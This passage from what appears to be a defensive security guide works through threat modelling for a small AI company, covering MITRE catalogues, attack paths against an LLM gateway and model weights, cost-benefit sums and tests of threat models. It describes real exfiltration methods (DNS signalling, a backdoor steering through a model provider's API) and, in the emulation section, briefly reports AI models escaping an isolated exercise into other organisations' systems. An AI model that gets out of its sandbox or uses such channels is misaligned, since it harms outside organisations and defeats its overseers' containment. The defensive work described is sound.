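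The mitigations in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) fall into three categories: policy, ordinary technical security and AI-specific measures. Some, such as code signing and encryption, link to their ATT&CK equivalents. Six, whose names begin with "Predictive AI", are meant for systems such as image classifiers, so Company R can skip them. The level of detail varies. MITRE explains what to count when limiting queries and warns that limits may not stop an attack that needs few requests. Its one sentence on encryption doesn't mention that a server has to decrypt a model to run it.

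D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, contains over 200 techniques in seven categories, according to ServiceNow's *MITRE DEFEND Framework*. MITRE's *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project* says security teams need to know which threats a defence's seller says it covers, how it deals with them and under what circumstances it works. America's National Security Agency funds the project, which drew on more than 500 patents and other sources.

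D3FEND connects attacks to defences through the things that both act on, such as files, processes and network traffic. An attacker who steals the gateway's keys has to read its configuration file, so the engineers can look up defences that act on files. These include encrypting the file, restricting who can open it and planting a decoy beside it. A defence found this way might be relevant but still not stop the attack. Encrypting the configuration file, for example, does little against an intruder who controls the gateway, because the gateway must be able to decrypt it.

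MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* offers two alternatives to searching the catalogue by hand: a table that matches ATT&CK's mitigations to D3FEND's techniques, and a tool that picks out ATT&CK techniques from a piece of text and recommends possible countermeasures. Company R could paste its own tables into that tool. MITRE's *D3FEND Graph Creation Process and ShadowCat Example* describes another tool, which lets a team draw an attack as a timeline and place its defences along it.

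AIDEFEND, a free catalogue created by Edward Lee, lists defences against attacks specific to AI. Help Net Security's *AIDEFEND* reports that the catalogue matches each defence to threats in ATLAS, MAESTRO and the OWASP lists. Users can also browse it by D3FEND's seven categories, which helps teams that use both. Infosecurity Magazine presents AIDEFEND as the counterpart to ATLAS, as D3FEND is to ATT&CK. Most of Company R's expected losses come from ordinary IT attacks, so its engineers start with D3FEND and use AIDEFEND mainly for the prompt injection attacks listed in their tables.

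These catalogues help teams find defences they hadn't thought of. They don't show how many attacks a defence would stop on Company R's own systems, or what it would cost there.

### Steps that many paths share

Comparing the attack paths side by side shows which steps recur. A defence at a shared step reduces several losses at once, so choosing defences this way produces a shorter list than looking them up one technique at a time. A table is enough for five paths, but a team with many could use Attack Flow, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

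| Step | A. Gateway | B. Poisoned package | C. Stolen cloud key | D. Stolen weights | E. Shared GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on Company R's machines | yes | yes | no | sometimes | no |
| Use a key or password that still works | yes | yes | yes | often | no |
| Send data out of Company R's network | yes | yes | no | usually | no |

The last row looks most promising because it includes the three paths with the highest expected losses. It omits path C because someone with a stolen cloud key can start new machines and mine on them, outside the network that Company R controls. In path E, the data leaves through a neighbour's machine.

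Real attacks point to the same step. The intruders in all three of Microsoft's cases and the malware in the poisoned LiteLLM packages relied on outbound connections.

### Outbound limits and locked-down gateways

With outbound limits, a firewall blocks every connection a server tries to open unless the destination is on an approved list. Microsoft recommends listing only the model providers and other services the system needs. Company R would also give its GPU servers a daily data allowance and set its weight storage to reject download requests from outside the company's network.

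The list of destinations matters more than a list of ports. Microsoft also advises blocking unusual ports, but the Kestra miner connected to its pool through port 443, the normal port for encrypted web traffic. The LiteLLM attacker's three ways of sending keys all used ordinary web requests, so a strict list of destinations should have stopped them.

Attackers still have ways around such a list:

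- **Name lookups.** The LiteLLM attacker also encoded signals in requests to DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. A firewall that filters only web traffic would miss them.
- **Approved services.** In 2025 Microsoft investigated SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands and returned stolen data through OpenAI's own interface, as MITRE records in an ATLAS case study. Company R's gateway has to reach its model providers, and a firewall that checks only the destination can't tell the company's account from a thief's.
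- **The way in.** The Kestra attacker saved some of the output in Kestra's own data store. Someone who can log in to such a system from outside could collect the data without the server opening a connection.
- **Exceptions.** Engineers often need something from a code-sharing site, and if they approve the whole site, an intruder can download tools from it too.

Unlike outbound limits, locking down the gateway is meant to prevent a break-in, by making the vulnerable software harder to reach. Microsoft advises companies to treat a gateway as one of their most sensitive stores of secrets, require a login for every interface and keep the management pages off the internet. Company R can't make its gateway completely private because its customers connect over the internet, but it can put a small, separate login service in front so that requests without a valid customer key never reach the gateway's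 code. It would also install urgent fixes within two days instead of once a month.

The separate login service is important because a product's own login can fail, as Kestra's probably did. But a badly configured service in front of the product can fail too. ATLAS includes a demonstration in which a researcher got past OpenClaw's login because of a mistake in the proxy that passed requests to it.

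Microsoft also recommends a managed secret store for the provider keys, and a separate gateway key with a spending limit for each team. If Company R gives each customer such a key, someone who steals one can spend only that customer's allowance. The secret store keeps the provider keys out of configuration files and backups, but the running gateway still needs them, and Wiz's decoys showed that some intruders know how to read keys from a gateway's memory.

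### Pinned packages and short-lived credentials

To pin packages properly, a team creates a lock file that lists every library, including the ones that other libraries need. The lock file records each library's exact version and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the package file. The installer rejects any package file whose checksum doesn't match. This would have protected a build during both attacks on LiteLLM, provided nobody updated the lock file while the malicious versions were available. Waiting a few days before adopting a new version would have prevented such an update, since PyPI removed the malicious releases within hours.

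A checksum can show that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded, but the file may already have been unsafe then. An ATLAS case study describes a package for the email service Postmark that was harmless until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. Its publisher then released a version that secretly sent them a copy of every email. Pinning a harmless version would have protected users only until they upgraded.

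Pinning also makes it easier to miss security fixes. Attackers tried to exploit the LMDeploy flaw less than 13 hours after the main warning, so a company that delays every update by a week would be exposed to such attacks. Company R needs an exception for urgent fixes, and an engineer should check what changed in each fix before it enters the build.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a secret leaks. A program proves its identity to a login service and receives a credential that works for perhaps an hour and allows only the actions the program needs. LiteLLM's October attacker used a key exposed 136 days earlier, by which time a one-hour credential would have expired.

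The engineers don't count short-lived credentials as reducing path D, because an intruder with a fast connection can copy Company R's weights within an hour. An intruder who controls a program can also keep requesting new credentials in its name. Narrow permissions help more in both cases. The build system, for instance, needs to deliver new versions of the company's software, but it doesn't need permission to start arbitrary containers on every GPU server. Short lifetimes don't help with path A either, because Company R's two model providers issue only long-lived keys.

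### Isolation and confidential computing

Isolation keeps one customer's programs and data away from another's. Containers are the cheapest form, but virtual machines separate customers better because each machine has its own operating system. A customer who rents whole servers, as Company R does, shares even less. Company R still has to separate its own customers, so it should give each law firm its own section of the retrieval database and check the firm's identity on every search. Otherwise a question from one firm could bring up another firm's contract.

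Isolation also applies inside a company. MITRE advises running AI agents' tools in sandboxes rebuilt from a clean image before each run. Doing this would probably have removed the hidden code from RAGFlow's container. Isolation fails when someone leaves an opening, such as Kestra's access to the Docker socket, or when both sides depend on the same compromised software. Jain and colleagues cite the XZ Utils backdoor, in which one tampered package could have given an attacker access to otherwise isolated machines.

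Confidential computing protects a model from the owner of the hardware. The processor and GPU create an enclave, a protected area that the cloud provider's control software can't read. The hardware encrypts data passing between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs in the same enclave. It can also produce signed evidence of which software it is running, so a company can check that evidence and release the key to its encrypted weights only to a server that passes.

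The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's main memory because the chip has to read them for every answer. The hardware controls which programs can read that memory, but Jain and colleagues argue that someone who probes the device or gets around its firmware could still recover the weights. The protection also fails if even one machine is outside the enclave. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10–20%. They have some reason to stress these limits, since they propose a complementary defence that scrambles how weights are arranged in memory.

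Confidential computing does little against the attacks that Company R most expects. An intruder who takes over the inference software is already inside the enclave, and an engineer with permission to download the weights can still do so.

### The costs and savings

The engineers now estimate the yearly cost of each defence and how much it would reduce the expected loss from each path. Like the losses, these figures are invented. The saving from outbound limits is

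$120,000 × 0.5 + $90,000 × 0.6 + $50,000 × 0.5 = $139,000.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Reduction | Yearly saving on its own | Yearly saving after outbound limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limits | $40,000 | A 50%, B 60%, D 50% | $139,000 | – |
| Locked-down gateway | $30,000 | A 80% | $96,000 | $48,000 |
| Pinned packages and short-lived credentials | $50,000 | B 70%, C 60% | $75,000 | $37,200 |
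| Confidential computing | $150,000 | D 30%, E 80% | $19,000 | $11,500 |

If the engineers looked only at the savings for each defence on its own, they would buy the first three. But the defences overlap. Outbound limits halve path A's expected loss to $60,000, so a locked-down gateway can save only 80% of that, or $48,000. It is still worth $30,000. Pinned packages and short-lived credentials are not worth $50,000, because outbound limits have already reduced path B's expected loss to $36,000:

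$36,000 × 0.7 + $20,000 × 0.6 = $37,200.

Company R therefore buys outbound limits and a locked-down gateway. Together they cost $70,000 a year and save $187,000, leaving an expected loss of $98,000. The order of purchase doesn't change these totals, only each defence's share of the savings. If the company locked down the gateway first, the gateway would account for $96,000 and the outbound limits for $91,000.

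The case for outbound limits is strong. Even if the chances of A, B and D were all at the bottom of the engineers' ranges, the limits would save $38,700, almost their full cost. The gateway saves more than it costs only if path A's chance is above about 19%, and the engineers' range for that chance starts at 10%.

The decision about packages could easily change. If path B's chance were 0.20 instead of 0.10, the saving after outbound limits would rise from $37,200 to $62,400, and the purchase would be worth its price. By the engineers' earlier reasoning, the break-even chance of about 0.15 corresponds to attackers poisoning one of the company's unpinned libraries about every three years instead of every four, and nobody at Company R can tell those two rates apart. The engineers should also ask for separate prices for the lock file and for replacing every long-lived credential. The lock file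 takes much less work, so it might be worth buying even if the two together are not.

The calculation assumes that each defence stops the same share of attacks whether or not the others are in place. That would be wrong if outbound limits and the locked-down gateway both stop mainly careless attackers. In the worst case, the gateway would stop every attack that the limits stop. Adding the gateway to the limits would then give path A only 30 percentage points more protection, worth $36,000, which still just covers the gateway's cost.

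### When confidential computing pays

Confidential computing is a poor buy for Company R at $150,000 a year. The engineers also check how much it would reduce the risk from paths D and E, which they had marked as threats to the company's survival. With outbound limits in place, the combined chance of the two paths is about 0.6% a year, and confidential computing would reduce it to about 0.37%. Company R can probably reduce the risk more, for less money, by keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people read them.

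For a company with more valuable weights, the answer may be different. If *L* is the loss from stolen weights and the chances stay the same, the yearly saving after outbound limits is

(0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.8) × *L* = 0.0023 × *L*.

This reaches $150,000 when *L* is about $65 million. A frontier laboratory could lose far more than $65 million, so it should seriously consider confidential computing even though Company R can ignore it.

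The $65 million threshold is for 16 servers, though. At the same price per server, a laboratory with 10,000 servers would pay about $94 million a year, and the threshold would rise to about $41 billion. But capable states have much more reason to attack a frontier laboratory, and if both chances were ten times higher, the threshold would fall to about $4.1 billion. A laboratory can lower its costs by keeping its most valuable model on a small part of its fleet and protecting that part first.

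The laboratory should also be less confident in the 30% and 80% reductions, because a state might be able to probe the hardware. Outbound limits are still the better first purchase. With a 10% yearly chance of theft and a $4 billion loss, halving the chance would cut the expected loss by $200 million a year.

### Coverage charts

Many companies choose defences to fill in a coverage chart. The chart is a copy of the ATT&CK matrix, and a technique turns green when the company has a detection rule labelled with it. A detection rule is a search that runs over a system's logs and raises an alert when it finds a match. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

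Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, tested whether coverage is a good measure of security. They examined the October 2022 rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products that watch computers for signs of attack. The products covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Coverage for Splunk and Elastic fell to about a quarter when the researchers counted only the rules that the makers rated as high risk. Much of the coverage therefore depends on lower-rated alerts, which a busy analyst would probably leave until last.

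Fifty-three of the techniques had no coverage in any of the three products. For 21 of these, the researchers found that the known detection methods worked poorly, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 are aimed at systems that these products don't monitor. The uncovered techniques included the theft of application access tokens and changes to rented cloud machines, both of which matter for AI infrastructure. A company that insisted on covering every technique would have to add many rules that often raise false alarms.

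Products also labelled the same threats inconsistently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two products had rules for. No two products shared a single technique label for 19 of them, and the labels matched completely for only one. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for detecting the same suspicious command. Elastic labelled it as an attacker communicating with a compromised machine, and Splunk labelled it as data theft. Both labels are defensible, but they would mark different techniques as covered.

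The study's data is four years old and covers ordinary computers more than AI systems. The researchers counted rules but did not test them against attacks. A MITRE employee they spoke to thought that varied labels might even be useful. That may be true when analysts use the labels to explain an alert, but not when a buyer adds them up. A risk assessment company told the researchers that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

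*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), from MITRE, proposes a more detailed measure of coverage. It counts the different ways of carrying out a technique and how many of them a company's rules detect. If there are eight ways and the rules detect two, the coverage is 2/8, whereas an ordinary chart would mark the technique green. The method also scores how hard each rule is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A free calculator does the scoring, but its detailed log mappings are for Sysmon and Windows Security events, so it is of little use yet for Company R's Linux servers.

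Company R can apply the idea by hand. In the attacks that Microsoft and Wiz described, intruders obtained keys from environment variables, a gateway's database, other containers' settings, a program's memory and a form where people entered new keys. Company R's gateway also keeps keys in its configuration file, a sixth source. A rule that watches only that file would turn Credentials in Files green but miss the other five sources, some of which ATT&CK lists under different techniques.

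Even a perfect measure of coverage would be a bad way to choose defences, because a coverage chart gives every technique's box the same weight. At Company R, a rule for PowerShell would turn a box green but save almost nothing. Outbound limits would save more than any other defence on the list, though they would change only a few boxes, mostly in the columns for communicating with a compromised machine and sending data out. Company R charts the techniques in its own tables to find places where it has no logs at all, and sets no target for how much of the chart should be green.

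## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

Company R's engineers can check specific claims in the threat model, such as the claim that the firewall will stop a stolen key from leaving the gateway. The implicit claim that nothing important is missing from the model is much harder to test.

### Emulating attacks

In attack emulation, a team safely repeats known attack techniques on its own systems to see which ones its defences block and which ones somebody notices. Before each step, the team should write down the result it expects, because a surprising result is otherwise easy to explain away.

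Company R emulates the attack on the LiteLLM gateway. Its engineers build a copy of their gateway with fake provider keys and no customer data. They start from the point where the intruder can already run code, so they don't need a working exploit. The company and the results are invented.

| Step | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| A second program reads the configuration file | noticed | not noticed; the file access log was off |
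| It sends a fake key to an unapproved address | blocked | blocked |
| It sends the same key inside name lookups | blocked | not blocked or noticed |
| It adds a login key to a service account | noticed at once | noticed 14 hours later |
| It keeps the processor busy for an hour | noticed | not noticed; the company monitored only its GPUs |

The threat model listed the right techniques but was wrong about what the company would see. The log had been off since the engineers last rebuilt the gateway, and nobody read the alert about the login key until the next morning.

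Caldera, MITRE's free emulation software, automates such tests. A small program on the test machine runs a chosen list of ATT&CK techniques, and the team can repeat the list after every change. MITRE is also preparing additions for AI systems. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the first scenarios covered prompt injection against company chatbots. MITRE planned to release the code alongside ATLAS and connect it to Caldera through plugins. Company R could adapt those scenarios to test for hidden instructions in contracts, but Caldera's existing Linux techniques cover more of the company's expected losses.

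A successful test may apply to only one variant of a technique, so Company R repeats the key theft test, this time reading the key from the gateway's memory instead of from its file. Emulation also can't reveal a technique that nobody thought to include.

The test itself needs to be contained. A configuration mistake let Anthropic's models out of a supposedly isolated exercise and into other organisations' systems. Company R checks that the copy can't reach its production systems, sets a time to stop the test, and gets permission from its landlord and providers for anything that touches their systems.

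### Exercises and published incidents

A tabletop exercise tests people by having one person describe an attack step by step while the others say what they would do. In Company R's exercise, a provider emails on a Saturday to say that the company has spent $20,000 since midnight. The engineers agree to revoke the key, then realise that only the finance director's account can do it. People in these exercises tend to describe what they ought to do rather than what they would do, so the company also times someone revoking a spare key.

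In a purple-team exercise, the people playing the attacker work alongside the defenders. SCYTHE's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Just Dropped. Here's What Changed and Why It Matters* suggests testing whether a team can tell when an attacker disables its logging. SCYTHE sells emulation software, but the suggestion is good. Company R had already missed a similar problem when nobody noticed that the file access log was off, so it adds an alert for any log that stops recording events.

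Replaying a published incident on paper is the easiest way to look for missing threats. The team should choose an incident it didn't use to build the threat model, or the test is circular. Company R had studied LiteLLM's October compromise only for what the malware did to users, so its engineers now replay it as if they were the publisher. One engineer reveals the attack a step at a time, and the others must point to a written entry in the threat model that covers each step before they hear the next.

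| Step in the attack on LiteLLM | Did Company R's model foresee it? |
|---|---|
| A key still worked months after its exposure | yes, from the keys in the notebook |
| It opened a tool whose agents held the owner's repository token | partly; the model covers agents' logins but not this token |
| New automated jobs sent out the build system's secrets | no; the code repository is not on the map |
| The owner's token switched off an approval rule | no |
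| One engineer's token started the release and another's approved it | no; the engineers had assumed that two tokens meant two people |

The engineers add the code repository to their map, along with the techniques an attacker could use against it. One incident is a small sample, so they plan to replay two more, chosen by someone outside the team.

### How much people miss

The best-known measurements of threat modelling come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams applied STRIDE to the design of a newspaper publisher's online system. Two experts checked every threat the teams reported, then counted how many applicable threats from a published STRIDE catalogue each team had missed.

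On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. About 81% of the reported threats were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. They found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour of analysis, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version with logins and access controls. They found 0.5 threats an hour and 31% of the threats that applied, and 76% of the threats they reported were correct.

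The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, but Scandariato and colleagues suspect the students didn't realise how much they had missed.

These numbers don't apply directly to Company R. The students had no working experience of the system, and the diagrams in the first two years averaged only 14 elements. The third year's diagrams averaged 47, so the lower hourly rate may be closer to what a real company would see, although the difference was not statistically significant. The experts also counted trivial and disastrous omissions equally. However, the students had more training than practitioners, who typically get two hours at most, according to one Microsoft account. At the two hourly rates, Company R's four engineers would find between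 8 and 29 correct threats in a four-hour afternoon of STRIDE.

The study also found that the third-year teams became more specific about login security, a benefit the counts don't measure. Before the analysis, they assumed the system would have some form of login. Afterwards, they specified strong passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. The study had only four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same system for longer.

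Later comparisons give little reason to prefer one method over another. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students apply STRIDE either to each element of a diagram or to each interaction between elements. They found no significant difference in speed or correctness, but couldn't show that the variants were equivalent. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment with 63 students in which attack trees seemed to produce more threats than misuse cases, which are short stories about how someone could abuse a system. Such results can change when researchers repeat a study. Mbaka and Tuma describe one experiment in which participants found more threats with a visual method than with a textual one, and a second in which the two methods were equivalent in quality. Of the 15 replication studies they reviewed, 11 used only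 academic participants.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested three methods designed for AI on a real company's software, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Nine of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language models were relevant to the software. Two methods covered four of the nine, and the third covered three. None found any supply chain threats, although Company R's most serious path starts with a public library. The study examined only the AI parts of one system, which may explain some of the gaps. Seven developers at the company studied preferred the one method with a software tool, but they judged it from a report without using it.

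Company R can estimate its own omissions by having two pairs of engineers work separately. Suppose one pair finds 18 threats, the other finds 15, and 9 appear on both lists. Biologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

18 × 15 ÷ 9 = 30 threats in total.

Together the pairs have found 24 different threats, so they have probably missed about six. The estimate assumes that every threat is equally easy to find and that the pairs don't share blind spots. Colleagues usually share some blind spots, so the number of missed threats is likely to be higher.

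### Drafts by language models

A language model can draft a threat model in minutes, but published tests show that its labels and priorities need checking. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five commercial models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories, and the best reached 72% accuracy. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested eight small open models in 52 configurations. Extra training on security or telecoms did not consistently help. Larger models generally did better, but not well enough to rely on. The researchers used only six threats so they could check every answer by hand. Both studies tested how well models sort threats that have already been found.

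*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system, built at Amazon Web Services, that carries out the whole threat-modelling process. It reads an application's source code, drafts threats and attack trees, labels each step with an ATT&CK technique and suggests defences. The researchers ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on seven sample applications. A separate program chose the labels by comparing the text of each step with ATT&CK's descriptions. The researchers also gave the same model the entire task in a single request and let it name the techniques itself.

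| Average per application | Full system | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques | 89 | about 29 |
| Labels that the raters could defend | 29% | 63% |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The full system would give a team about 70 defensible labels and 170 bad ones. If the single request also labelled every step, it would give about 55 defensible labels and 32 bad ones. Checking the labels takes much longer than drafting them. At two minutes a label, an engineer would need about eight hours to check the full system's draft.

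Three language-model raters judged the results, and a fourth could only confirm or lower their scores. The raters came from the same model family as the model that wrote the drafts, so they may miss the same problems. A model from another family agreed with them on 12 of 14 sampled labels. Leo and colleagues chose applications small enough for an expert to review in one sitting, and they warn against applying the numbers to larger systems.

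*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used a model's draft to check a catalogue of threats to a protocol that AI agents use to make payments. After compiling the catalogue, the researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, a drafting tool, with GPT-5.3 on five versions of the design. All 124 entries it produced matched something already in the catalogue. This is mildly reassuring about the catalogue, but the tool and the researchers worked from the same definitions, which made agreement more likely.

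People should also be involved in ranking threats. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did. The experts may have rated the risks too high, but a company that let a model rank its threats might put off work that its own staff would consider urgent.

Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests, but they still can't use facts that nobody gives them. A model reading Company R's code would not have found the sixteenth GPU server, which appeared only on the landlord's invoice. Company R therefore draws its own map, writes its own list of threats, and only then asks a model what is missing. An engineer checks every suggestion against the map before adding it to the list.

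### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Emulation sometimes shows that a company has logged an attack but can't tell it from normal activity. A thief who copies Company R's weights with an engineer's login leaves much the same record as the engineer would. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous if defenders can't determine the person's intent from what they can observe. Its example is looking up a computer's network settings, which administrators do all the time. Attackers exploit this ambiguity by using tools already on the machine.

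Feffer and colleagues propose using three kinds of context. Peripheral context is information from outside the company, such as a report that criminals are targeting legal software. Chain context is whatever else happened before, during or after the action. Technique context covers who took the action, with what commands, when, and where in the network.

A company can combine these signals in two ways. With direct correlation, it raises an alert when a particular set of dependent actions occurs, which suits detecting a known attacker or tool. With loose correlation, it raises an alert when several mildly suspicious actions involve the same account or machine, in any order. Feffer and colleagues found that the drawbacks of enforcing a strict order often outweigh the benefits.

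Suppose Company R has 30 accounts. On a given day, each has a 5% chance of connecting from a new address, a 10% chance of working outside normal hours and a 2% chance of reading the weight storage for the first time in a month. Separate alerts would go off about five times a day:

30 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 5.1.

An alert that needs all three would go off about once every 333 days:

30 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.003 a day.

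The real rate would be higher because the signals are not independent. A travelling engineer may well work at odd hours from a new address. The combined alert would also miss a thief who used the engineer's laptop at lunchtime, so Company R still needs its daily limit on outgoing data.

Choosing the right logs matters as much as writing the right detection rule. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) look for the smallest set of logs that can support a reliable alert. They score each log on its detail, noise and speed, how hard it is to evade, how many variants of a technique it captures and how much context it adds. They keep cost separate because it differs between companies. To detect theft of the weights, Company R would start with the cloud storage access log, which records downloads from anywhere. A log on a GPU server would miss someone who used a stolen storage key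 from home. Seven companies helped test the scoring, but the paper gives no figures for how much it reduces false alarms or missed attacks.

### When to revise the threat model

Company R ties each kind of system change to the part of the threat model it affects. A yearly review is too slow for systems that change every week, and a full review after every change would take all of the engineers' time.

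| Trigger | How Company R finds out | What it reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A new component, or new access for an old one | a question on every purchase and deployment form | the map, and the techniques for that component |
| Attackers start exploiting a flaw in software it runs | warnings from CISA and the software's developers | the chance of that attack path, and whether the fix is urgent |
| An incident at Company R or a similar company | its own alerts, published reports | the assumptions that failed, with a replay on paper |
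| A new catalogue version | MITRE's release notes | technique labels, detection rules and new techniques |
| Six months without any of these | a calendar reminder | every assumption, with one emulation |

MITRE's *Version History* shows a new ATT&CK release roughly every six months, usually in April and October. ATLAS now changes monthly. Most updates need little work. Between versions 19 and 20, the Enterprise matrix grew by only five techniques and four sub-techniques. Company R can't wait for the catalogues to list every new threat, though. Foundjem and colleagues found several threats that ATLAS did not yet list, including the theft of models through commercial interfaces.

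The April 2026 release was an exception because it split the Defense Evasion tactic in two, which changed what existing labels meant. Stealth, which covers attackers who hide, kept the old identifier, TA0005. Defense Impairment, which covers attackers who disable or damage the defences, received a new one, TA0112. An old record that uses the name "Defense Evasion" is clearly out of date, but one that uses only the identifier still looks valid and may now list an attack that switches off logging under Stealth.

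Company R wrote its threat model with version 20, so the tables in it are unaffected. But the company has 40 older detection rules labelled TA0005, of which 28 detect hiding and 12 detect disabled defences. If nobody updates the labels, the company's chart will show 40 rules for Stealth and none for Defense Impairment. The engineers might then buy a product to cover Defense Impairment, which 12 of the rules already cover.

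Software can help with only part of the update. According to *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Elastic's rule editor now offers only the new categories, but customers have to find and relabel their own custom rules. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes an item-by-item comparison of versions 18 and 19, which the engineers can use to sort the 40 rules. Relabelling alone doesn't improve security because, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out, no attacker changed their behaviour the day version 19 was released. D3 suggests using the occasion to test whether the rules work, and Company R runs each of the 12 rules that detect disabled defences against its test gateway before relabelling it.

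### Signs of a poor threat model

Someone who didn't write the threat model can often spot its problems in an hour:

- The map is out of date. The latest cloud bill lists machines or services that the map doesn't.
- The threats are too general. They would read just as well with another company's name at the top.
- The authors hid their doubts. No entry says "unverified", even for systems that belong to a supplier.
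- Nobody maintains it. The names beside the assumptions include people who have left.
- The company wrote it to justify what it already had. Every threat has a defence, and the company owned all of them beforehand.
- Nobody has tested it properly. The record contains no failed test and no threat that someone added after an incident.
- It doesn't affect decisions. The engineers can't name anything they built, bought or switched off because of it.

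## Whether better threat modelling gives a company an advantage

MITRE calls its ATT&CK catalogue a "gold standard for turning cyber threat data into a strategic advantage". The catalogue is free, and in a 2022 survey more than 80% of North American organisations called it critical or very important to their security operations. Because competitors can use the same catalogue, a company can gain an advantage over them only through how it applies the catalogue to its own systems.

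"Advantage" could mean four things here. A company might lose less to attacks for the same security spending, respond faster than its attackers, be a harder target than other companies, or win over customers, insurers and regulators. Company R could have one of these without the others.

### Fewer losses for the same money

The standard model of how much to spend on security comes from two professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that is protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Its expected loss is the chance that someone attacks, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the cost if it does. Spending *z* dollars lowers the second chance. The best amount to spend is the *z* that maximises

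expected loss before spending − expected loss after spending *z* − *z*.

At that point, one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. The model relies on several assumptions:

- The company faces a single threat in a single period, and can't change how often attackers try.
- Even the first dollar helps, and each further dollar helps a little less.
- The company is risk-neutral, so it doesn't mind whether it loses $50,000 for certain or has a 1% chance of losing $5 million.
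- No loss is catastrophic.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of curves relating spending to risk, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. It is often much less, and for one simple type of curve it never exceeds 25%. In the second family, very exposed information can cost too much to protect. In one example with $400,000 at stake, the company should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%.

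Company R's expected yearly loss was $285,000 before it bought any defences, so its ceiling would be

$285,000 ÷ e ≈ $105,000.

The company spends $70,000, which is within the limit. The engineers had already rejected the $50,000 package measures, which would have pushed spending over the limit.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling applied to every curve that met their conditions, and *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by Willemson, showed that it doesn't. The counterexample is a threat that a company can remove almost completely if it spends enough. Suppose complete protection would cost Company R $285,000, and spending *z* leaves (1 − *z*/285,000)² of the risk. The best amount to spend is then $142,500, or half the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition, Willemson also found cases in which the best amount is close to 100% of the expected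 loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on using the model, notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% limit to many other curves. Willemson sees no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's curves describe any real company.

Several of the model's assumptions also don't hold for Company R. It can't buy a fraction of its outbound limits, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs raise the ceiling. If $20,000 of the spending were a fixed cost, the ceiling would be about $125,000. The outbound limits also protect against three attack paths at once, which the model doesn't cover. The theft of the weights might bankrupt the company, so it shouldn't be risk-neutral about that loss. Finally, attackers react to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who makes choices, and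 the defender's best spending is then generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure.

The $285,000 is very uncertain. The ceiling would be about $30,000 if every chance were at the bottom of the engineers' ranges and about $272,000 if every chance were at the top. Company R can use the ceiling as a reason to question a large budget, but it shouldn't reject a good defence because of it.

Threat modelling helps a company decide what to buy more than how much to spend. Suppose a competitor with the same systems and risks buys the locked-down gateway and the package measures. Both are sensible choices, and Company R estimates that together they would cost $80,000 and save $171,000. Company R spends $10,000 less and saves $16,000 more, so it is $26,000 a year better off. If its engineers spent 150 hours on the threat model at $100 an hour, this would take $15,000 from the first year's gain. Against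 a competitor that bought only confidential computing, Company R would be $248,000 a year better off. The size of the advantage depends mostly on how badly other companies choose. These savings are based on the threat model's own estimates, so they can't prove that it works.

### Responding faster than attackers

A threat model can save time when someone publishes a new flaw. Company R's inventory lists the exact build of each component, so an engineer can check within minutes whether the company runs the affected version. A company without such a list has to search its servers first.

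Company R now installs urgent fixes on its gateway within two days. Attackers don't reach every server at once, so a shorter delay helps, even though two days would have been too slow to beat the first attacks on Sysdig's decoys. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, ranks the speed of installing fixes as the second most effective measure. In one of those studies, the insurer Coalition's customers were 33% more likely to make a claim if they had a single unfixed critical flaw.

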